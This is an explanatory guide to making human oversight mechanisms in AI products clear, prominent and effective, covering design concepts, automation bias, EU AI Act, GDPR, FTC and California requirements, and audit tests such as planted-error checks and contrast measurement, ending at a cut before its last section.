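# Clear and prominent human oversight in AI products, and how to assess it

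## What human oversight in an AI product is, and what clarity and prominence add

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system while it is in use and intervenes when needed to reduce its risks. Examples include a radiologist correcting an AI-written scan report and an office worker reading an email before an AI assistant sends it. Many AI products depend on this oversight because technical safeguards do not remove every error beforehand. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires that people can effectively oversee the systems the Act classes as high-risk. How well oversight works depends partly on details of interface design, such as where a warning appears and what happens after someone presses a button.

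Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a working definition from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They describe oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to particular people and trains them to do. In their account, these people monitor the system by comparing its behaviour with a benchmark, such as a legal standard or a professional norm. They can intervene by correcting an output, halting a process or passing a case to someone with more authority. Gaube, Langer and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

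The word "deliberate" describes oversight in a hospital better than oversight in a chat window. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues do not count a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot as oversight personnel, and they note that the AI Act puts no duty of oversight on private end-users. Consumer products still rely on these users to do the checking. The word *overseer* therefore has to cover anyone a product relies on for checking, whether an appointed professional or an ordinary user, including users who don't know they have this role.

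The two basic arrangements for oversight differ in what happens when the person does nothing. With a *human in the loop*, the system's output or action takes effect only after a person acts on it, so an absent overseer causes a delay. For example, an email the system has drafted stays unsent. With a *human on the loop*, the system runs while a person watches and can step in, so an absent overseer lets errors through. A remote operator who monitors a fleet of self-driving cars is on the loop. Having a human in the loop is often safer, but errors can still get through if that person clicks "yes" without reading the output.

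### The mechanisms

An *oversight mechanism* is any part of a product that allows or requires a person to check, refuse, correct or stop the system. The common kinds place very different burdens on the overseer.

| Mechanism | What it is | What the person has to do | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | A standing general notice that the system may be wrong | Remember it, and work out alone which outputs to doubt | The output stands |
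| Warning | A message about a particular risk, which appears when the risk arises | Notice it and take the step that avoids the harm | The output usually stands, though some warnings block the task |
| Approval prompt | A dialogue for allowing or refusing one action before the system takes it | Judge that one action | The action waits |
| Required review step | A point in the work that nobody can pass until a person has examined the output | Look for errors, often with no hint that there are any | The work waits |
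| Override | A control for replacing or undoing an output | Recognise that the output is wrong, and usually supply a better one | The output stands |
| Stop control | A control that halts the system | Realise in time that something is going wrong | The system carries on |
| Default setting | The behaviour that a product has until someone changes it | Nothing, unless the default is a bad one | The default applies |

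In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, a paper on computer security, Cranor places messages on a scale from passive to active. An icon that changes colour is passive because it is easy to ignore. At the active extreme, the person must respond before continuing with the task. For example, the Firefox browser blocked a suspected phishing site until the user clicked a link to override the block. The same reasoning applies to AI products, where disclaimers are near the passive end and required review steps are at the active end.

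A more active warning is not always better, and Cranor advises choosing according to how severe the hazard is, how often people meet it and how much depends on their response. She adds that specialists regard warnings as a last resort for hazards that designers cannot remove. Default settings are one way to remove a hazard. For example, early antivirus programs asked the user what to do about every virus, but later ones repaired or quarantined the file by default. This takes the person out of the loop, which is sensible where the software makes the better decision.

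### One product in two versions

An invented product ranks job applicants. Applicants record answers to interview questions, and the software transcribes the answers and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, more so for applicants whose first language is not English, and some suitable applicants get low scores as a result. This weakness comes from a hiring example that Gaube and colleagues worked through. The product proposes rejecting everyone who scores below a cut-off, and a recruiter must confirm each rejection before the letter goes out.

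In the open version, each proposed rejection fills the screen. The recruiter sees the score, the transcript, a player for the recording and, if the sound was bad, a warning that the score may be unreliable. Two buttons of equal size, "Reject" and "Keep in the running", appear underneath.

In the buried version, the recruiter sees a name, a score and one large "Confirm" button. Everything else, including the only button for refusing, sits behind a small grey link marked "More".

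Both versions put a human in the loop and record that a recruiter confirmed the rejection at a given time, and a sales brochure could describe them identically. Agreeing takes one click in either version, but disagreeing in the buried one means opening the link and searching. According to the German science news service idw, participants at Dagstuhl intensely debated how to avoid situations like this, in which it is much easier to go along with the AI's suggestion than to raise a well-founded objection.

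The buried version lacks prominence and clarity. *Prominence* is how likely the intended person is to notice a mechanism at the moment it matters. *Clarity* is how well that person understands its message, what is at stake and what they can do. A product can have either without the other. If the "More" link flashed orange, every recruiter would notice it, but few would guess that it led to the refusal button. A well-written help-centre article about transcription errors would be clear, but hardly any recruiters would read it while rejecting applicants.

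*Effectiveness*, meaning how far a mechanism reduces the errors or harms that get through, is another separate matter. Suppose the open version looks the same on screen, but an overnight program sends rejection letters to everyone below the cut-off, whatever the recruiter pressed. The "Keep in the running" button is still large and plainly worded, but it does nothing. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call this a pseudo-option. Their examples are a stop button that malfunctions and a workplace that by default disregards what the overseer does. They distinguish pseudo-options from real options that are merely unattractive, such as halting a whole production line, which is expensive but does stop the line. An auditor who examined only the screen could not tell a pseudo-option from a working control.

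### From appearing to acting

Several steps separate an oversight mechanism's presence in a product from an averted error, and researchers mapped these steps for product warnings well before the current generation of AI. Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue* summarises the Communication-Human Information Processing (C-HIP) model, in which a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. If nothing blocks the process, the receiver notices the message, keeps paying attention to it and understands it, and then the receiver's beliefs and motivation determine whether they act. Cranor adapted the model to computer security, adding interference with the message and the receiver's ability to take the action it calls for.

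In an AI product, the chain has five steps: the mechanism appears, and the person notices it, understands it, takes it seriously and acts on it correctly. Each step can fail in its own way, even in the open version of the hiring product.

- The audio check may miss a bad recording, in which case no warning appears.
- The recruiter may not see the warning. Cranor cites studies in which some users had never noticed the lock icon in their web browser, and an eye-tracking study in which most participants did not even look for it.
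- The recruiter may read "low audio quality" and understand the words without realising that the right response is to play the recording. Cranor separates comprehending a message from knowing what to do about it.
- The recruiter may know what to do and not bother, because earlier warnings turned out to be false or because listening takes four minutes.
- The recruiter may decide to keep the applicant and press the wrong button, or press the right one and have no way to tell whether the letter has already gone.

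These losses compound. Suppose 80% of cases get through each of the five steps. The share that ends in the right action is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Perfect prominence would raise the noticing step to 100% and the total to 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which still leaves most errors in place. The multiplication is only a rough guide because, as Cranor warns, the steps are not strictly linear, and people skip some and repeat others.

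A required review step often has no message to prompt the overseer, who has to look for problems. Gaube and colleagues describe this as signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify stepping in. The cues must be available, and the person must detect them and interpret them correctly. In the buried version, a recruiter who never opens the link sees only a name and a number, and can't tell from those that the transcript is garbled, however diligent they are.

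### Habituation and automation bias

*Habituation* is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated message. It affects an early step in the chain, noticing the message. Someone who has dismissed the same dialogue forty times may close it before taking in the text. Cranor warns that frequent active warnings about minor hazards may also lead people to ignore similar warnings about severe ones. A designer who adds an approval prompt for every trivial action can therefore make users less likely to notice the prompt for an important one.

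*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A person can be looking at the output and have noticed every button around it, yet not be searching for reasons to disagree. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational to direct attention elsewhere. If nothing bad happens for a while, the result can be what earlier researchers called "learned carelessness". This makes a highly accurate system hard to oversee, since its rare errors can come after months in which the overseer had good reason not to look.

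Seeing the AI's output first makes the problem worse. A judge who sees a high predicted risk of reoffending becomes more likely to find the risk high, and pays more attention to information that supports the prediction. The recruiter who sees "31" before hearing from the applicant is in the same position. One possible remedy, which Sterz and colleagues mention, is to withhold the AI's output until the person has reached a view.

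This tendency can lead to *overreliance*, which is accepting AI output that is wrong. An auditor can measure overreliance by counting the wrong outputs a recruiter accepted, but can only infer the tendency behind it, because tiredness or ignorance of the job would produce the same count.

### Four conditions, and why a visible button can be useless

The chain describes what happens to a mechanism. Sterz and colleagues instead set out four conditions that the overseer must meet, which the working group on definitions at Dagstuhl also used.

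*Causal power* means that the person can change the system or its effects in a relevant way. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button. The overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report the problem to the provider. An override that appears on screen for only a fraction of a second does not give the overseer causal power.

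*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. The overseer does not need perfect knowledge, but a doctor with little experience of a disease may not notice when an AI misdiagnoses it.

*Self-control* means that the person can choose a course of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues illustrate its loss with someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect.

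*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests due weight. A hiring manager who must invite only the strongest-looking candidates and also correct unfair scores has conflicting duties. An employer can also weaken these intentions by accident. If every override requires a written justification, some people will accept a doubtful output to avoid writing one.

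Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions are met, so strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. A big, well-labelled button gives the overseer some causal power, provided that it works, and its label gives a little knowledge. But a recruiter using the open version of the hiring product may have 200 rejections to clear by five o'clock and a manager who looks only at time-to-hire. That recruiter can see the refusal button but has no time to learn which applicants need it and, because of the manager's target, much less wish to find out.

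Some experimental evidence supports treating power and knowledge as connected. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This is evidence about how overseers feel, but it provides little information about how many errors they catch.

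The four conditions also don't set a threshold for "sufficient" knowledge. The amount needed depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues keep the wording vague on purpose. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), takes a similar approach in a checklist for automated decisions, which calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight of high-risk processing but accepts that lower risks may justify something lighter. The conditions are therefore most useful for explaining why a mechanism fails, while finding out whether it fails requires quantitative data.

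### Counting what an overseer catches

The *detection rate* is the share of errors that the reviewer refuses or corrects. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly refuses or changes. The *approval rate* is the share of all requests that the reviewer allows. Usually nobody knows which outputs were wrong, so an auditor may run a *planted-error test*, inserting known errors into the material under review and counting how many the reviewer catches.

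Suppose the hiring product proposes 100 rejections, of which 10 are mistaken. One recruiter refuses 15 of them: 6 of the 10 mistaken ones and 9 of the 90 sound ones. This recruiter's detection rate is 60%, false-alarm rate is 10% and approval rate is 85%. A colleague refuses 15 at random without opening a single file. The colleague's approval rate is also 85%, but the detection and false-alarm rates are both 15% on average. Someone who saw only the approval rates would think the two were equally careful.

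## What laws and standards require

Legal texts are an auditor's first source of criteria, and they differ in how much they require. Some require only that an oversight mechanism exist, others that people notice it or understand it, and a few that it work. A rule that requires effective oversight would distinguish the careful recruiter from the colleague who refuses at random, while a rule that only requires a person to take part would treat them alike.

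Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce some form of human involvement in AI-driven decisions, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025). The EU's AI Act is more specific than these countries' rules.

### Oversight of high-risk systems

The Act's main oversight provision, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, applies only to high-risk systems. Recruitment is a listed high-risk area, so the invented hiring product would normally be covered. Adding a recruiter would not change that. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026.

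Article 14 places its duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the assigned overseers must be able to do:

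- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The first three abilities concern what the overseer understands, and the last two require certain controls to exist. The word "effectively" also requires oversight to work. However, Article 14 doesn't explicitly require controls to be prominent. It calls for a stop button but doesn't specify where it should be. An auditor who found the refusal button behind the grey "More" link would have to argue that a control people can't find doesn't enable them to refuse.

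Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports that argument by calling for mechanisms that guide and inform overseers about whether, when and how to intervene (text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A recital helps courts interpret a duty but doesn't create one by itself. Article 14 also allows lighter oversight, because measures must be "commensurate with the risks" and the five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

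The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

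Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply clear and comprehensible instructions that describe the oversight measures. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. In a hiring product, for example, the provider is responsible for the refusal button, while the deployer is responsible for ensuring that recruiters have enough time to review the rejections. An audit of the interface alone therefore doesn't cover the deployer's duties.

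Article 6(3) of the Act also lets providers assess for themselves whether a system in a listed area poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules. One ground for exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act sets no standard for the reviewer and that no authority checks the provider's assessment beforehand. Users can still rely too much on a system that only supports a decision, and Article 14 would not protect them if the system were exempt.

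### Notices under Article 50

Article 50 covers many more products, including ordinary chatbots, but it requires less. Providers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Under Article 50(5), providers must give people this information "in a clear and distinguishable manner" no later than their first interaction with the system.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define "clear" and "distinguishable". Information is clear if the person concerned can notice it, understand it easily and access it, so the definition covers prominence as well as clarity. Information is distinguishable if people can easily tell it apart from other information and from its surroundings. A notice fails if people can easily overlook it in normal use, for example because it appears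 only in a manual, in the terms of use or under several layers of menus. Calling a chatbot an "assistant" is too ambiguous to suffice, and so is a general statement that a website's services use AI.

In its guidelines, the European Commission expects one prominent notice before the first interaction to be enough in most cases. It says reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as AI companions, health advice or conversations with children. It also warns that notices can cause "banner blindness", where users get so used to them that they stop noticing them. The guidelines do not specify how many reminders would do more harm than good, so an auditor needs evidence about users to decide whether a given frequency is right.

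The guidelines come close to regulating approval prompts for AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. An agent should disclose that it is an AI to the person instructing it at key steps, including the point of authorisation. But a prompt could include this disclosure and still leave the user unsure which files the agent is about to delete.

The same limit applies to Article 50 as a whole. *Label Me This* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, points out that a label tells people how content was made, but not whether it is true or what to do if it is wrong. A chatbot can meet the duty to disclose that it is AI without warning users about errors. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. The guidelines' definition of "clear" is still a useful benchmark for a refusal button or a warning, provided the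 auditor says the comparison is an analogy.

### What applies now, and what comes later

The Act's most demanding oversight rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators fast-tracked the amendment so that the new deadlines would take effect before the original one of 2 August 2026.

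| Duty | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Transparency notices under Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking, for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit and education | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

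According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed and do not depend on when technical standards are ready. Under a transitional rule, a high-risk system that is on the market before its date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although separate rules cover systems intended for public authorities. If the hiring product went on sale in November 2027 and stayed much the same, a private employer could use the buried version for years without Article 14 applying.

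Article 50, by contrast, already carries penalties. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement.

Official guidance on Article 14 has been slower to arrive. The draft guidelines of May 2026 covered which systems are high-risk, and Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that further guidelines on the obligations would follow.

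Technical standards could define "effectively" more specifically. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are preparing standards for the AI Act, including a framework covering logging, transparency and human oversight. Delays in these standards and in setting up national authorities were among the reasons for the postponement. ISO/IEC 42105, an international project for guidance on human oversight of AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. Such guidance is voluntary and would not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

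### "Clear and conspicuous" in the United States

The United States has a longer record of defining prominence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its consumer-protection agency, often settles cases through orders that require a company to make a disclosure "clearly and conspicuously". Under the standard definition in these orders, the disclosure must be difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Its size, contrast, location and time on screen must make it stand out, and nothing else in the communication may contradict it. If the company targets a particular group, such as children or older people, reasonable members of that group must be likely to notice and understand the disclosure.

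On websites and in apps, the disclosure must also be "unavoidable". Under some orders, a disclosure does not qualify if the consumer has to click a link or hover over an icon to see it. In practice, a person completing a task in the normal way must come across the message. The buried hiring screen would fail this test because a recruiter can confirm a hundred rejections without opening "More". A message at the bottom of a long page might also fail if the button that completes the task is at the top.

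The ban on contradiction is especially relevant to AI disclaimers. A company might place a warning about mistakes under its chatbot's text box but use its home page to promise answers "you can rely on". An auditor who checked only the chat window would miss the conflict.

FTC orders bind only the companies named in them, but they show other companies how the agency interprets the general ban on deception. They concern what consumers see, so they don't normally cover a professional reviewer's override button. The definition covers prominence and clarity, but not effectiveness.

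California uses similar wording in SB 243, its 2025 law on companion chatbots. If a reasonable person could be misled into believing that the chatbot is human, its operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it is artificial. For users the operator knows are minors, the chatbot must by default give a reminder at least every three hours of continuing interaction to take a break and that it is not human. An auditor can easily check the interval by running a session and timing the messages, but this shows little about whether teenagers keep reading the reminders.

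### When human involvement counts

Some laws apply only to decisions made without a person, so companies have a reason to add one for appearance's sake. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for some contracts, for decisions that legislation authorises and for explicit consent.

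Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require oversight to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that this can be true even when the person responsible at the lender has real power to decide otherwise.

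They conclude that a company could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. For example, a trained recruiter with full authority might follow the hiring product's score in nearly every case. A high rate of agreement does not by itself show carelessness, so an auditor would also need to find out why reviewers depart from a score and whether they look at anything else before agreeing. The law may also change, as White & Case report that proposed amendments to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

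California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making, adopted in 2025, are more explicit. Their definition covers technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the reviewer:

- knows how to interpret and use the output;
- reviews and analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision;
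- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, including employment decisions, have until January 2027 to comply with the resulting duties. In the buried version of the hiring product, a recruiter who presses "Confirm" after seeing only a name and a score would not meet the second condition. In the open version, meeting it depends on whether the recruiter examines the transcript and recording. The conditions cover the review and not its results, so a recruiter who studied every file but missed every garbled transcript would still count as human involvement.

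A comparable EU rule for published text already applies. Deployers must label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and excludes spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval. The exemption no longer applies if AI substantively changes the text after an editor has signed it off, so an auditor would compare the approved version with the published one.

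### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) explains why a person's formal presence is such weak evidence. The paper disclaims any legal interpretation, but it draws a useful line between a procedural formality and *meaningful* oversight, in which a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions. It then lists twelve assumptions that it considers mistaken or misleading, in three groups:

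- **The technology.** The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and it will hand control to a person in unusual cases.
- **People working with it.** Automation does not influence human judgement. A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. Overseers have the authority to decide and adequate means to override. Humans and machines work better together, and transparency and explanations improve oversight. Oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings.
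- **The overseers themselves.** They know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions.

Poland's public employment service shows how formal authority to override an algorithm can be hard to use in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers were allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An audit that checked only whether an override function existed would have missed these obstacles.

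The EDPS also describes a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to estimate the risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but often followed the tool's recommendation. Where reviewers rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS proposes a presumption of automation, under which the deployer should treat the system as if it were acting autonomously and organise oversight accordingly. The proposal is close to the reasoning in SCHUFA but has no legal force.

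Cases like these show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. An auditor can use them to decide what to check, but they don't justify presuming that oversight has failed in a particular product.

### Can a law require awareness of automation bias?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. The legislative history does little to explain why. The European Parliament had warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement and that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective, but the final recitals no longer contain that warning.

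The requirement is difficult to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. Courts infer states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases, but a single decision rarely reveals automation bias. A recruiter who accepted one wrong score, for example, may have misheard the recording. Psychologists usually need many decisions to establish a bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect that recreating a workplace as an experiment after the event would usually cost too much. For now, they regard expert testimony as the only viable proof. An expert could examine what overseers learned about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

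Article 14 also requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but they control only some of its causes. Providers control the interface and the instructions, while deployers control workload, training and much of the working environment. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26(2), read together with Article 14, should make deployers responsible for the causes they control. Neither article states this expressly.

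People can also disagree about whether a result is an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats selection rates as fair if each group's rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. An overseer might still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law does not depend on the 80% figure. If people disagree about the right result, it is hard to prove that a bias led the overseer away from it.

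Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider does not "enable" awareness of automation bias merely by displaying a message about it. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so in their view someone has to assess whether the awareness measures worked. They would also like standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. A requirement aimed only at getting overseers to accept fewer outputs could backfire, because a provider might encourage them to reject too many sound ones.

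Most of Article 14 concerns design, which an auditor can test without knowing what anyone is thinking. For example, an auditor could give comparable recruiters either the open or the buried version of the hiring product and include ten garbled transcripts that had produced unfairly low scores. If recruiters caught seven on average with the open version and two with the buried one, this would be strong evidence that the buried design made oversight worse, whether or not the recruiters could define automation bias. Comparing false-alarm rates would show whether the open version merely encouraged refusals.

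This reply is convincing for override controls, stop controls and the presentation of evidence. It also avoids the dispute over fairness if the planted errors have undisputed answers, as a garbled transcript does. It is less complete for awareness itself, because the test measures overreliance but not its cause. A test today also can't prove what influenced a particular decision last year. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that empirical testing of every oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require something so expensive for all high-risk systems.

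### From legal phrases to observable tests

The legal texts generally leave the choice of test open. The tests below are practical interpretations, and passing one would not guarantee compliance.

| Legal phrase or rule | What it requires | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| "Effectively overseen" (AI Act, Article 14(1)) | The mechanism works | Run a planted-error test under normal workload and record the detection and false-alarm rates |
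| "Remain aware" of automation bias (Article 14(4)(b)) | Overseers understand the risk | Ask overseers when the system tends to be wrong, then see how often they accept planted errors |
| "Correctly interpret" the output (Article 14(4)(c)) | Overseers understand the output | Show them sample outputs and ask what each one means and what they would do next |
| "Disregard, override or reverse" (Article 14(4)(d)) | The control exists and works | Refuse a test case and check that the output has no effect afterwards; compare the steps needed to accept and to refuse |
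| "Stop" button and "safe state" (Article 14(4)(e)) | The control exists and works | Press it during a realistic task, time the halt and inspect the state the system is left in |
| Separate verification by two people (Article 14(5)) | Two independent checks take place | Try to proceed with one confirmation; check whether the second person reviews the match or just the first person's answer |
| "Competence, training and authority" (Article 26(2)) | Overseers are equipped to act | Examine training records and workloads, and find out what managers do after an override |
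| "Clear and distinguishable" (Article 50(5)) | People notice and understand the notice | Let new users complete an ordinary task, then ask what they saw and what it meant |
| "Unavoidable" (FTC orders) | People encounter the disclosure | Complete the task on a phone and a computer without opening optional links, and record whether the message appears |
| Reminder every three hours (California, SB 243) | The notice exists and recurs | Run a continuing session on a minor's test account and time the reminders |
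| "Based solely on automated processing" (GDPR, Article 22) | A person has real influence | Compare decisions with scores, and examine what reviewers consulted before agreeing or disagreeing |
| Human involvement (California's rules on automated decisions) | A qualified person analyses the case and can change the result | Check whether reviewers open the relevant evidence, can explain the output and can make a different decision stick |

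## Inspecting the product

An auditor can run many of these tests without test users. With an account, a stopwatch and a screen recorder, one person can find out whether a refusal button exists, how many clicks it takes to reach and whether pressing it has any effect. This kind of inspection requires few resources, and someone else can repeat it to check the result.

By inspecting a product, an auditor can confirm that a warning appears, but not that anyone notices it, understands it or acts on it. The auditor's own reaction is a poor guide, because the auditor is looking for the warning and a recruiter with 200 rejections to clear is not. Bad results are therefore more conclusive than good ones. If the hiring product's low-audio warning never appears on phones, recruiters using phones cannot respond to it, but if it does appear, they may still miss or ignore it.

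### Every route to the same outcome

The auditor begins with the outputs and actions that matter, such as a rejection letter, and lists every way of reaching each one. There are usually several. A recruiter might reject applicants on the website or in a phone app, one at a time or with a "select all" box. An employer's own software might also send rejections through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets programs use a system without opening its screens. The auditor then completes the task by each route, as an ordinary user would, and records:

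- where the mechanism appears, and whether it is visible without scrolling;
- when it appears, and how long it stays;
- how many clicks away it is;
- what happens by default if the person does nothing;
- whether a setting removes it, and who can change that setting.

The open version of the hiring product looked sound on a desktop computer. A full walkthrough might produce this record:

| | Website | Phone app | API |
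|---|---|---|---|
| What sends the letter | Recruiter presses "Reject" | Recruiter presses "Reject" | Employer's software sends a command |
| Low-audio warning | Beside the score while the case is open | Pop-up that lasts three seconds | A data field that the employer's software may ignore |
| Reaching the recording | One click | Two screens of scrolling, then one tap | A separate request |
| Refusing | One click | One tap | Possible only if the employer has built a review screen |
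| If nobody responds | The case waits | The case waits | The letter goes out |
| Setting that removes the warning | None | "Hide tips" | None needed |

The API route has no human in the loop unless the employer adds one. On the phone, the pop-up may be too brief to read. A recruiter who reads 240 words a minute needs five seconds to read a 20-word warning, and longer if they aren't already looking at it.

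The auditor also has to test what the controls do, for example by pressing "Keep in the running" on a test case and checking that no rejection letter goes out.

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, show why an auditor should record where a disclaimer appears and how many clicks it takes to reach it. A Guardian investigation of February 2026, published in the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found no disclaimer on medical summaries when users first saw them. Users had to press "Show more" and read to the end to find a notice, in smaller, lighter type, that the answer might include mistakes. Google did not deny this, but replied that the summaries often advise people to seek medical attention when appropriate. An auditor should record that advice separately from the disclaimer, since an answer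 can contain either without the other.

A feature can also differ depending on how users access it. Schwartz (October 2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* that some summaries about films and television shows had lost their "AI Overview" label on desktop computers but kept it on phones.

Differences between an API and a chat window are harder to see. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through both to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as that between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Changing the API's settings to imitate the chat window did not reliably close it. The benchmarks did not count warnings or disclaimers, and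 the researchers could match the API and chat models only approximately because companies do not disclose exactly which version answers in the chat window. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that users get the same answers from a chatbot as testers get through its API.

### Measuring contrast

Anyone can call a notice "faint", but a contrast ratio lets another inspector check the claim. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), defines the ratio as:

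(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the relative luminance, roughly the brightness, of the lighter colour, and L2 is that of the darker one. Black has a luminance of 0 and white a luminance of 1, so the ratio runs from 1:1 for identical colours to 21:1 for black on white.

Suppose the "More" link in the buried hiring screen is the grey #8E8E8E on a white background. The code gives red, green and blue the same value, 8E, which is 142 in ordinary numbers. Dividing by the maximum of 255 gives 0.557. A screen's light output does not rise in proportion to this value, so WCAG converts it:

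((0.557 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 ≈ 0.27

For a grey, this is also the luminance, so the contrast with white is (1 + 0.05) / (0.27 + 0.05), or about 3.3 to 1.

W3C's *Contrast (Minimum)* sets a minimum of 4.5:1 for normal text, so the link fails. The minimum for large text is 3:1, so the same grey would pass in a big heading. The U.S. Access Board's test procedure *8. Contrast* rules out rounding, so even 4.499:1 fails. On white, the slightly darker grey #777777 fails at 4.48:1, while #767676 passes at 4.54:1. Inspectors should take the colours from the page's code, because a colour picked from a screenshot may be wrong where software has smoothed the edges of the letters.

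A notice can pass this test without being prominent. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)*, the criterion exists so that people with moderately low vision can read the text. A disclaimer with a contrast ratio of 4.6:1 passes even if everything around it is larger and at 21:1. The criterion also exempts inactive controls, so if the hiring product greys out "Keep in the running" until the recruiter has typed a reason, the greyed-out label has no minimum contrast. To assess prominence, an auditor should also record the contrast and size of the neighbouring text and the distance between the notice and the button that completes the task.

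### Comparing acceptance with refusal

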